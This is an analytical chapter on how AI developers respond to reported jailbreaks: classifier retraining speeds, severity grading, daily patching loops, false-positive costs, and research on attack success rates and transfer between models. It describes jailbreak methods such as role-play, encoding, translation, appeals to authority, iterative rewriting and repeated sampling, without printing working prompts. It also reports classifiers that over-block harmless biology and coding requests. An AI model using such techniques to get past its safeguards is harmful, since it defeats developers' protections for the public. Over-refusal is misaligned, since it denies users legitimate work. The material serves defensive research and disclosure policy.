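A developer can often respond to a jailbreak by retraining a safety classifier, which is far smaller than the main model. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, does this in 16 to 24 hours. This weakens the argument that disclosure pressure can't speed up fixes because retraining a model costs too much. That argument may well hold for the main model. If it does, the developer's cost of fixing a flaw a week sooner (*c* in the earlier inequality) would almost always exceed its share of the harm (*sL*).

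### Six ways to respond

The table runs roughly from the fastest response to the slowest, except that withdrawal comes last because it is the most drastic.

| Response | What changes | Reported time | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts | Who can use the model | None reported | The jailbreak still works for everyone else |
| Changing instructions | The text ahead of every conversation | About a day for Grok in May 2025 | Unrelated answers can change too |
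| Rolling back | Which version users get | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Retraining a classifier | The filter around the model | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor, at most 18 days for Claude Fable 5 | The filter may block more harmless requests |
| Training the model further | The weights | None reported | Any behaviour can change, so the developer must test everything again |
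| Withdrawing the model | Whether anyone can use it | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Every user loses the product |

Blocking an account stops one person. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might block accounts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer's classifiers log every request they reject. A user who keeps making suspicious requests temporarily loses access, then gets a warning and then a ban, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities.

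A banned user can open another account, so a ban only adds the effort of opening one. The hypothetical developer checks identities to make this harder, and has a separate team of testers measure how long it takes to get back in. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 10 hours, and the attacker loses four accounts along the way and needs 5 hours to replace each one. The bans have tripled the attacker's effort to 30 hours without any change to the model. Bans help much less once somebody publishes the jailbreak, because readers can use it from accounts with a clean record.

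OpenAI first responded to the flattering GPT-4o by changing its instructions. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a related method, in which a language model writes a short text that the system adds to each user's message to neutralise a reported jailbreak. With one example of each jailbreak technique and no other data, this worked better than retraining a classifier, but it barely improved with more data, and the classifier then did better. Hurried edits are also risky, since two of Grok's public failures came from changes to its instructions.

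A rollback rarely stops a jailbreak. Further training of the main model might stop one, but nobody in this literature says how long that takes or what it costs. Ming and colleagues call it costly to repeat. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, add that it uses a lot of resources and can make the model less creative. Both groups build classifiers, so they have some reason to stress the drawbacks of further training. But the GPT-4o episode supports them, because that update passed OpenAI's formal evaluations and a user trial, and OpenAI still had to roll it back.

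Withdrawing a model takes little engineering, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed, but it ends the developer's sales of that model and cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong.

So the claim that retraining is too expensive applies to only one of the six responses. Whether disclosure pressure can work on jailbreaks depends largely on how well the cheaper responses work, and the evidence is strongest for the classifier.

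### Teaching a classifier from a few examples

Peng and colleagues noted that attackers had broken even the strongest defences within hours of release. So they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, instead of trying to build a model that resists them all.

Their method can start from a single successful example of a jailbreak technique. A language model writes about 1,000 variations on it, aimed at different harmful requests. The developer then trains a small classifier on these variations and on harmless messages, and uses it to check users' messages before they reach the main model. The researchers tested this with six techniques against three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, and used another model to judge whether each attack succeeded.

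After one example of each technique, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attempts using the same technique, and more than 15-fold for altered versions of it. A 50% success rate, for example, would fall to about 0.2% for the ordinary attempts and 3% for the altered ones. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, the average success rate was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they added the generated variations. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

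*Rapid Response* shows how few examples a developer needs, but it doesn't report how many hours the work takes. The six techniques were already well known, and the researchers made the altered versions without trying to defeat this particular classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system adapts might design attacks around it.

Yang and colleagues tried to make reporting jailbreaks unnecessary. Their classifier, tiny by current standards, flags messages that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two training updates, though the slowest case took 38. When Ming and colleagues ran the same system on six new threats, it never reacted to two of them. Both involved misinformation in ordinary language, so the messages didn't look unusual.

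Automatic detection therefore can't replace outside reports. Sangfor's system also scans for unfamiliar topics, but its staff learn of new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. Even a one-day fix can't start until the developer knows about the problem, and the developer can learn of it from a private report just as well as from publication.

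Sangfor's figures are the best available on speed, because they come from a product in use. Between April and June 2026 the company faced 15 new threats, and its system closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the training data handled poorly. Staff took it over after the system failed twice. Before this system, staff handled at most three or four threats a month.

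Ming and colleagues say the system takes about a fifth of the time that staff needed. Their own ranges, 16 to 24 hours for the system and 40 to 90 for staff, are consistent with anything from under a fifth to three fifths. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the product, so an outside test would be welcome. They checked the classifier against three published attacks it had not trained on, and it did nearly as well on those as on Sangfor's own traffic. A more serious limit is that the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, while many chatbot jailbreaks unfold over a long conversation.

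### How a developer ranks a report

Suppose a researcher reports a new cyber jailbreak to a developer that grades reports as Anthropic proposes and retrains its classifier as Sangfor does.

Someone first has to notice the report and confirm it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. At Sangfor, staff take about two hours to confirm a threat and prepare the evidence, which is nearly all the human work in a successful round. They describe the technique and collect at least 30 examples, so they have more to do when a researcher sends only one prompt.

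Next the staff decide how urgent the report is. Anthropic's draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff score the jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that existing tools can match | Output that greatly speeds up experts |
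| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A technique for one vulnerability | A technique for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

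According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's example ratings include CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 for an SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials.

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j, to explain capability gain. Java programs all over the world relied on Log4j, and when the flaw came to light in December 2021, it received the maximum severity score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have greatly increased attackers' capabilities. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing and be rated CJS-0.

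Publication can therefore lower a jailbreak's score as well as raise it. If the vulnerabilities a jailbreak helped find become public, scanners and other models can soon find them too, and the jailbreak's capability gain falls.

Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a secret jailbreak scores 3, 2 and 2 on the first three. It scores 0 on discoverability, so its total is 7. If the researcher posts it online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, although the model hasn't changed. Whether that moves the jailbreak to a higher level depends on the cutoffs between levels, but publication can never lower this part of the score.

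The scale is poorly suited to coordinated disclosure because none of its four axes covers the publication date. A report with a 30-day deadline scores the same as one that the researcher has promised never to publish. Anthropic could use its discretion to raise the score as the date approaches, but a deadline isn't among the reasons it lists for doing so.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, and the developer does the scoring. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system, which also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale would let a researcher compare how two developers rated the same technique.

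### From grading to release

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. These would presumably be quick, crude steps taken before the lasting repair, such as banning accounts or blocking more requests in the affected area.

At Sangfor, language models take about five hours to write some 4,000 training examples. Half are harmful requests that use the new technique, and half are harmless. When the threat is a new subject rather than a new technique, the harmless examples stay on that subject, so that the classifier learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones instead of blocking the topic. A second stage, which takes about three hours, discards faulty examples, keeps all those that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies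 with low confidence, and drops many of the easy ones.

Training then takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors, or 48 processor-hours. If renting each one costs $3 an hour, the total is $144. Writing the examples costs extra, and the classifier has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a large developer would pay more. Even so, the computing bill is unlikely to prevent companies of that size from responding.

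The developer must also test that the new classifier works and still handles earlier threats. Sangfor uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. A perfect score is 100. The company releases the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, the company generates new data and starts again. If it is in between, the company adds a corrective round of training, which takes about eight more hours. It trains each version from the same base model, so it can discard a bad one without side effects.

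The whole process took 16 hours for four of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, and 24 hours for the other two. Anthropic may have needed up to 18 days for Fable 5, which could do far more damage than the chatbots that Sangfor protects. Ming and colleagues say the pace at Sangfor now depends on how quickly new threats appear and how long release review takes.

Disclosure pressure is more useful when repairs are quick. Suppose a report waits 30 days before anyone starts on it, and the repair then takes one day. Pressure that eliminates the wait cuts the time from private report to patch by 97%. If the repair takes 90 days of training and testing, eliminating the same wait cuts that time by only a quarter. Pressure can help most with reports that nobody has looked at, such as the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI.

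### A daily patching loop

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that fixes jailbreaks in batches rather than one at a time. It collects jailbreaks that its output classifiers catch, that people post online, or that researchers submit for a reward. It also buys them on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. The developer adds them all to its training data and updates both the classifiers and the main model every 24 hours.

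Daily updates look realistic for classifiers, given Sangfor's results, but much more ambitious for the main model. Clymer and colleagues describe what a good argument for safety would contain, and don't claim that any developer updates its main model daily.

They also explain how to test the loop. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get through a list of harmful questions in an afternoon, before any daily update. A real amateur would spend most of the day on other things, such as trying to carry out the instructions, and might benefit from only three answers a day. So during testing the developer patches after 24 hours or three successful answers, whichever comes first. Because jailbreaks are rare, the developer can also make several variations of each one and give them to different testers to see how reliably the patches work.

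Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers to complete a harmful project and can use three a day. A jailbreak that lasts one day yields three answers, one that lasts 18 days yields 54, and one that lasts a month yields 90, which is enough. The loop works by closing each jailbreak before it yields enough answers to complete a project, although the attacker may find another.

If the loop fails, the hypothetical developer has one month to get the risk back below its limit, and in an extreme case it restricts access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call this deadline arbitrary. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the risk took about three months to pass the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough. But the simulation's parameters were only examples, and the result depends on attackers needing weeks or months to do serious harm.

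If a few harmful answers are enough to cause serious damage, no patching process is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues leave that case open, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be adequate if a single harmful answer can do substantial damage. Jailbreaks that produce such answers are also the most dangerous to publish, so the developer has to find them before releasing the model or keep the capability away from the public.

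### The price in harmless requests

A classifier estimates how harmful a request looks, not what the user intends, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks requests. Anthropic sets that threshold low to create a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly more innocent may get it past the classifier, but if the margin is wide, the user has probably gained only something harmless that the classifier was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic said this was the case with the Amazon technique.

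Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of them malicious. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the malicious requests and 1,000 harmless ones. A wider margin blocks nine more malicious requests but also 9,000 more harmless ones. Because nearly all the traffic is harmless, even a small rise in the false-positive rate affects many people.

Most of *c* may therefore come after the repair, because the engineers finish the new classifier in a few days but it blocks harmless requests for as long as the company uses it. After the Amazon report, Fable 5's new classifier blocked harmless requests, although customers still got an answer from an older model.

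A fast fix doesn't always block harmless requests along with the attack. Sangfor's classifier wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless test requests written in one unfamiliar style before retraining, and under 2% afterwards. The retraining data included harmless requests in that style, so the classifier learned to tell them apart from the attacks. A developer that leaves out such examples can still block the attack, but will probably block many harmless requests too.

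Anthropic's biology safeguards followed this order on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. On August 7 it announced that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. The classifier still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

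A developer under pressure can impose a broad block quickly, then spend much longer narrowing it. A software vendor does something similar when it switches off a faulty feature until the patch is ready. If the public stops paying attention once the jailbreak fails, the pressure to narrow the block has to come from customers who want their harmless requests answered.

Better classifiers have reduced the side effects of blocking harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a system trained from written rules about what to block, which developers can adapt to a new subject by changing the rules. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a very simple detector to read every conversation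 and a larger classifier as a second stage. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. It added 3.5% to computing, but that figure is relative to the previous system, so it can't be compared directly with the 23.7%.

Developers can also cut false positives by deciding that some requests no longer need blocking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. So within about three months, Anthropic was allowing much of the behaviour that had led the government to shut the model down.

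### Which flaws resemble a software patch

Responding to a jailbreak of a hosted model that already has classifiers takes a similar amount of work to responding to a software flaw. The engineering takes between a day and a few weeks, while vendors took 61 days on average to fix the flaws that Google Project Zero reported. However, a classifier makes mistakes every day, whereas a length check added to fix a software flaw rejects only overlong messages. The software patch also removes the flaw, while a retrained classifier may still miss reworded versions of the attack.

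A developer without good classifiers has to spend more, because it must build them first. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. But cost alone is a weak excuse for a company that can afford to train a leading model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that competing developers already use.

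When the damage from prompt injection depends on what the product lets the model do, engineers can respond by changing ordinary code, as OpenAI did within one business day for ChatGPT Agent. Teaching the model to ignore every instruction hidden in a document requires further training and may never work completely.

Safety failures vary even more in how hard they are to fix. If a recent update caused the failure, rolling it back may take less work than most software patches. A specific, recurring falsehood is also fairly easy to deal with. A round of targeted retraining raised the F1 score of Sangfor's classifier from 22 to 99 on one kind of territorial misinformation. A general habit, such as flattering users or making up facts, has no clear boundary for a classifier to learn, and blocking the answer wouldn't help much because the user wanted a correct one. These flaws need changes to the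 main model, so the argument about retraining costs is strongest for them, and publicity is least likely to get them fixed quickly.

A developer can protect every user of a hosted model at once by replacing a classifier, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. Open-weight models lack this advantage over software.

The same reach makes a poor fix more harmful. A company that distrusts a software patch can test it first and delay installing it. Users of Fable 5 had no such choice when Anthropic brought the model back with a classifier that blocked more of their ordinary coding work.

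## Whether fixes remove the flaw or only the published example

After a programmer adds the missing length check, the program rejects every overlong message, whatever its content, and anyone with the source code can confirm this by reading the new line. A retrained classifier gives no such assurance, because it only estimates how harmful a request looks. The main model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A safeguard change therefore makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. In its post on bringing back Fable 5, Anthropic accepts that software vulnerabilities are easier to patch than jailbreaks, and calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

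Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it when asked repeatedly. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old open-weight model, in plain words and without a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three judging methods found a harmful answer. After they sent each request 100 times, a language model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal reading of the answers put the share at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training suppresses harmful answers without removing them, though they say some of the successes may be garbled text that the judge mistook for harmful answers.

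### The example, its variants and the whole class

Developers and journalists use the word "fix" for results that differ a great deal in how much they protect.

| What stops working | How an outsider could check | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| The published example | Send the same prompt again, many times | Reworded versions of the same technique |
| Its variants | Change the wording, the subject and the settings | Other techniques that use the same weakness |
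| The whole class | Ask new testers to find any way through, knowing that their failure proves little | A different weakness |

Peng and colleagues' classifier stopped new attempts with the same technique far more reliably than it stopped altered versions, which illustrates the difference between the first two rows.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much more often an attack succeeds when its other versions are counted along with the best-known one. They used a published method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get another model to answer it. The rewriting model can use role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. Across 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, appeals to authority worked best, succeeding on 69, while at least one of the three approaches succeeded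 on 88.

If the developer had then blocked every appeal to authority and changed nothing else, it could truthfully have announced that the most effective version no longer worked. But an attacker who switched to logical argument would still have got answers to 55 of the 100 requests.

An attack that disguises requests in an invented code gave a more extreme result. The best of its 36 settings worked on 81 requests to the same model, but every request got through under at least one setting. Llama-3.1-8B, the most resistant of the three models tested, answered 17 requests under the best setting and 43 under at least one. Small open-weight models are much easier to attack than Fable 5, so these figures don't carry over, but the gap between one setting and all of them combined probably exists for larger models too. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal advise defenders to use the combined figure when deciding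 what to patch first.

Whether a jailbreak works depends on context as well as wording. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the harmful request and the jailbreak the same and changed only the context. It concluded that a success rate measured in a model's default state can be incomplete. A developer that tests its fix only in empty conversations could therefore miss failures in a product that gives the model a role or a long conversation history.

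CNAS wants US agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak together with its variants before they judge how severe it is.

### What it means to block 99% of attempts

Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts. If it blocks exactly 99%, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as for Google's hard-to-reproduce reports. If the classifier blocked 99.9%, that chance would fall to about 10%, and the attacker would need 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%.

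Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the true figure could be far from 63% in either direction.

One reason is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. In an experiment described in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a judge scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For most prompts the score never changed, but for nearly one in five it ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest. Repeating a prompt therefore soon works if its score varies this widely, but makes no difference if its score is constant.

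Suppose one request in 100 always gets past the classifier and the other 99 never do. The classifier still blocks 99% of attempts, but an attacker who picks one request and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, instead of the 63% they would have if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. Any other mix of success rates across requests with the same average gives a chance in between, so 63% is the most an attacker can achieve by repeating one request. An attacker who tries 100 different requests also has a 63% chance that at least one works, but a request that works may not be the one they wanted answered.

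Attackers who learn from refusals can do better than those who only repeat a request. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had an uncensored model attack three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. In the strongest attack, the attacking model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the others for up to three rounds. Of the 477 successes against Fable 5 that Franco counted by round, 247 came in the first, whereas the same small chance in each round would have produced about a third in each. An attacker who fails at first therefore has a worse chance on later attempts than the formula assumes.

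The developer also reacts. Someone who sends 100 suspicious requests from one account may lose it before the attempt that would have worked.

Anthropic's figure is also narrower than "99% secure" because it covers only the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind the figure or say whether they included reworded versions. The company adds that in the few remaining cases, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, 63% is at most the chance of getting an answer that wouldn't help.

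*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, is about harmful projects that need many exchanges with the model, where a single answer matters less. An attacker who needs 60 answers has to make about 6,000 attempts if 1% succeed, compared with 120 if half succeed. Making 6,000 attempts is slow, and monitoring staff would probably notice. But if one of the early successes uses wording that works every time, the attacker can reuse it to get each remaining answer in one attempt.

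### Published jailbreaks over time

If publication pushed developers to remove flaws, old jailbreaks should stop working. An early study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that some jailbreak prompts still worked months after people had shared them online, where developers could read them too.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. They applied each method to 60 harmful questions and counted an attempt as successful only if the model understood the question and answered it completely. Newer models generally resisted the methods better, and the trend was clearest within a single series.

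This fits the idea that developers learn from published jailbreaks, but we would see the same result if safety training had improved in general. Huang and colleagues compared successive models, not the same model before and after a publication, and had no unpublished methods for comparison. Some jailbreaks may also look fixed when they never worked very well. They did much worse than their inventors had reported, because the rewriting changed the harmful question so much that the answer no longer addressed it.

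Franco's results include better evidence that a developer can almost close a whole class of attacks. He also tried ready-made disguises that don't adapt to refusals, such as encoding a request, splitting it into pieces or asking the model to play an unrestricted character, the kind of prompt that gave *Do Anything Now* its name. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, he confirmed 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). He credits modern safety training with largely closing these well-documented holes.

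Publishing a technique can help one developer train against it while it keeps working on other developers' models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, applied known techniques to eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, and role-play was still among the most effective techniques.

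Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. Franco ran two attacks in full against both Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5. They succeeded in 8.19% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.72% on Fable 5.

### How the judge and the number of attempts change the result

An attack's success rate depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and judged the answers in three ways. The crudest method counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The most demanding uses a language model to check whether the answer is specific and convincing.

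One attack translates the request into a language that the model handles poorly. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the crude method, the highest rate among the eight attacks, and in 2.7% by the demanding one, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

A developer could measure an attack with the crude method before a fix and with the demanding one afterwards, and report that success had fallen from 96% to under 3%. Both numbers would be accurate, but the apparent 97% reduction would require no change to the model.

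Huang and colleagues tested eight judging methods from earlier research on 330 human-labelled answers. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, but even the higher figures can mislead because only 73 of the answers were real successes (calculated from the published error rates). A method that rejected every answer would therefore be 78% accurate. One of the eight scored 78% and missed every real success. Another found nearly all of them, but fewer than a quarter of the answers it labelled as successes were real ones. Huang and colleagues' own method was 97% accurate on a test set they had built.

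The number of attempts can also reverse which attack ranks higher. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues first gave a rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and gave an attack that hides the request in a story one answer. The rewriting attack scored higher, 64% to 32%. When they gave the rewriting attack one search and the story attack five answers, the story attack scored higher, 66% to 16%. The change altered how the rewriting attack searches as well as how often it tries, so the count alone may not explain the reversal. They also didn't repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance.

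The finding about Fable 5.1 holds up against some of these problems. Franco sent every apparent success to five judge models from different companies and counted it only if at least four labeled it harmful. Individual judges labeled between 20% and 66.5% of the answers harmful, so the number of judges required to agree greatly affects how many successes are counted.

| Judges who had to call the answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
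|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least two | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust of the three under every rule, but the ranking of Fable 5.1 and the older Opus 4.8 reverses between two judges and three.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round than Fable 5, with a newer attacking model, so part of the increase between them could come from a better attacker. He trusts the direction of the difference but not its size, and notes that running Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the question.

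Part of the increase also came from the newer model answering more often. Fable 5 answered 56% of the adversarial prompts and Fable 5.1 answered 76%, and an unanswered prompt can't produce harmful output. Among the prompts each model answered, the strongest attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, a fairly small difference. Anthropic had relaxed some safeguards between the two versions to block fewer harmless requests, which may be why Fable 5.1 answered more often, though Franco didn't test this.

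The success rate of a simple attack that makes one persuasive appeal and never adapts changed much more, rising from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The model answering more often doesn't explain the increase. Over the same period, the strongest attack's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Anthropic evidently improved one area while another got worse. A jailbreak fixed in one version may therefore work again in the next unless the developer re-runs its old tests before each release, as Sangfor does with its classifier.

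A jailbreak's success rate can also fall because the model isn't capable enough to follow it. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow them. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not, and the benchmark's designers list failure to understand the altered request among the possible reasons. A more capable successor could understand the jailbreak and comply.

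### What a developer can truthfully announce

A developer can block the published prompt and truthfully announce a fix even though a reworded version still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, which is plausible if a fix means that the reported technique stops working most of the time. Franco's results on ready-made disguises suggest that some developers can eventually do this for a whole class of techniques, but neither source shows that a developer can do it within a disclosure deadline.

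Partial fixes also change the case for immediate publication. Suppose a jailbreak does 1 unit of harm a week while secret and 3 once public, and publication leads to a fix in 4 weeks instead of 20. If the fix ends the harm, immediate publication results in 12 units of harm and secrecy in 20.

Now suppose the fix leaves a tenth of the harm. Over a year, secrecy leads to 23.2 units of harm, with 20 before the fix and 3.2 after it. Publishing immediately leads to 26.4 units, with 12 before the fix and 14.4 after it, because more people know the technique and keep using what still works. With these invented numbers, publishing immediately is better only if the fix removes more than about 93% of the harm.

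In this example, disclosure pressure still helps if the threat of publication is enough to get the jailbreak fixed. If the developer fixes it in 4 weeks while it is still secret, harm over the year totals 8.8 units. The total rises to 18.4 if the researcher then publishes the full method, which is still less than under permanent secrecy. Researchers therefore have a reason to withhold technical details after a partial fix, as they often do in coordinated disclosure, but the risk of a partial fix is a poor reason for a developer to demand permanent secrecy.

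The researcher could also agree with the developer in advance on what counts as a fix. They would run the same test before and after the fix, with the same judge, the same number of attempts and a set of variants the developer hasn't seen. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success rises with the number of attempts, which would show whether a fix stops a determined attacker or only a casual one. All of this assumes the researcher knows when the developer has changed something, and they don't always know.

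People who defend partial fixes reply that making an attack harder is useful in itself. If a fix cuts a technique's success from 50% to 1% of attempts, an attacker needs 50 times as many attempts, and many will give up or lose their accounts. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak leading models differ more than a hundredfold, so some models are much better protected than others even though none is immune. The reply is convincing as long as each attacker has to do the work themselves. Once somebody posts a variant that works, everyone else can use it without that work, so the developer has to fix variants as fast as people publish them.

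Software patches can also be incomplete, as Google Project Zero has reported, and like partial fixes to models, they leave users exposed after a fix is announced. But a researcher who gets past a bad software patch can usually show the vendor the exact path through the code to close, while one who gets past a retrained classifier only has another example to add to its training data.

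## Flaws shared by many models

A developer that fixes a jailbreak protects only its own users. The same prompt may still work on other companies' models, and those companies may not know about it. Researchers say a jailbreak "transfers" when it works on a model other than the one they found it on. Transfer matters for disclosure pressure because one publication can embarrass several developers at once, and each can point out that the others have the same flaw.

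### Why one jailbreak works on several models

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Some also start from the same open-weight base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research found that different models tend to learn similar fragile patterns, so an input that confuses one often confuses another.

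In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer more predictably between similar models, using 20 open-weight models from three families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and measured how similar two models were by how closely their internal representations agreed on which prompts were near each other. They then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks.

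The similarity test used only harmless prompts, so it didn't measure how the models refuse. The result therefore suggests that shared jailbreaks come partly from how models represent language in general, which is harder for a developer to change than a classifier.

Angell and colleagues, however, call transfer inconsistent and hard to predict, especially for models with a lot of safety training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared attacks and found that the one that transferred best had an average success rate of about 43% on other models. Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak written for a 70-billion-parameter model that also worked on one with 125 million parameters. If that happens often enough, a developer could try suspicious requests on a small model first.

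### An experiment with identically trained models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how many jailbreaks two models with the same origins share. They started with 75 base models, three trained separately on each of 25 mixtures of text. Training runs on the same mixture differed only in random details, such as the order of the text. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

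They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and used another model to label which answers were refusals. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between refusal rates across the prompts, where 1 means a perfect match. They also counted how many of the prompts that worked on one model at least nine times in ten worked as reliably on the other.

| What the two models share besides safety training | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
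|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same mixture of text, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Models with the same base model share the most jailbreaks. Training on the same text adds little to this overlap. The mixture of training text affected how often jailbreaks worked on a model, but had much less effect on which prompts worked.

The 58.7% is still high, since only about 22% of the prompts worked reliably on a typical model (calculated from the published shares). A prompt that worked on one model was therefore nearly three times as likely as an average prompt to work on another model with different training text. This is partly because some jailbreaks are strong and some requests are easy to get answered on any model. When the researchers removed both effects from one group of prompts, the correlation between models with different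 training text fell to 0.365, while it stayed at 0.946 for models with the same base model.

Only about 13 of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts (0.4%) worked reliably on all 150 models. In one set of twelve models, which came from three training runs on the same mixture of text, 151 prompts (4.7%) worked reliably on all twelve.

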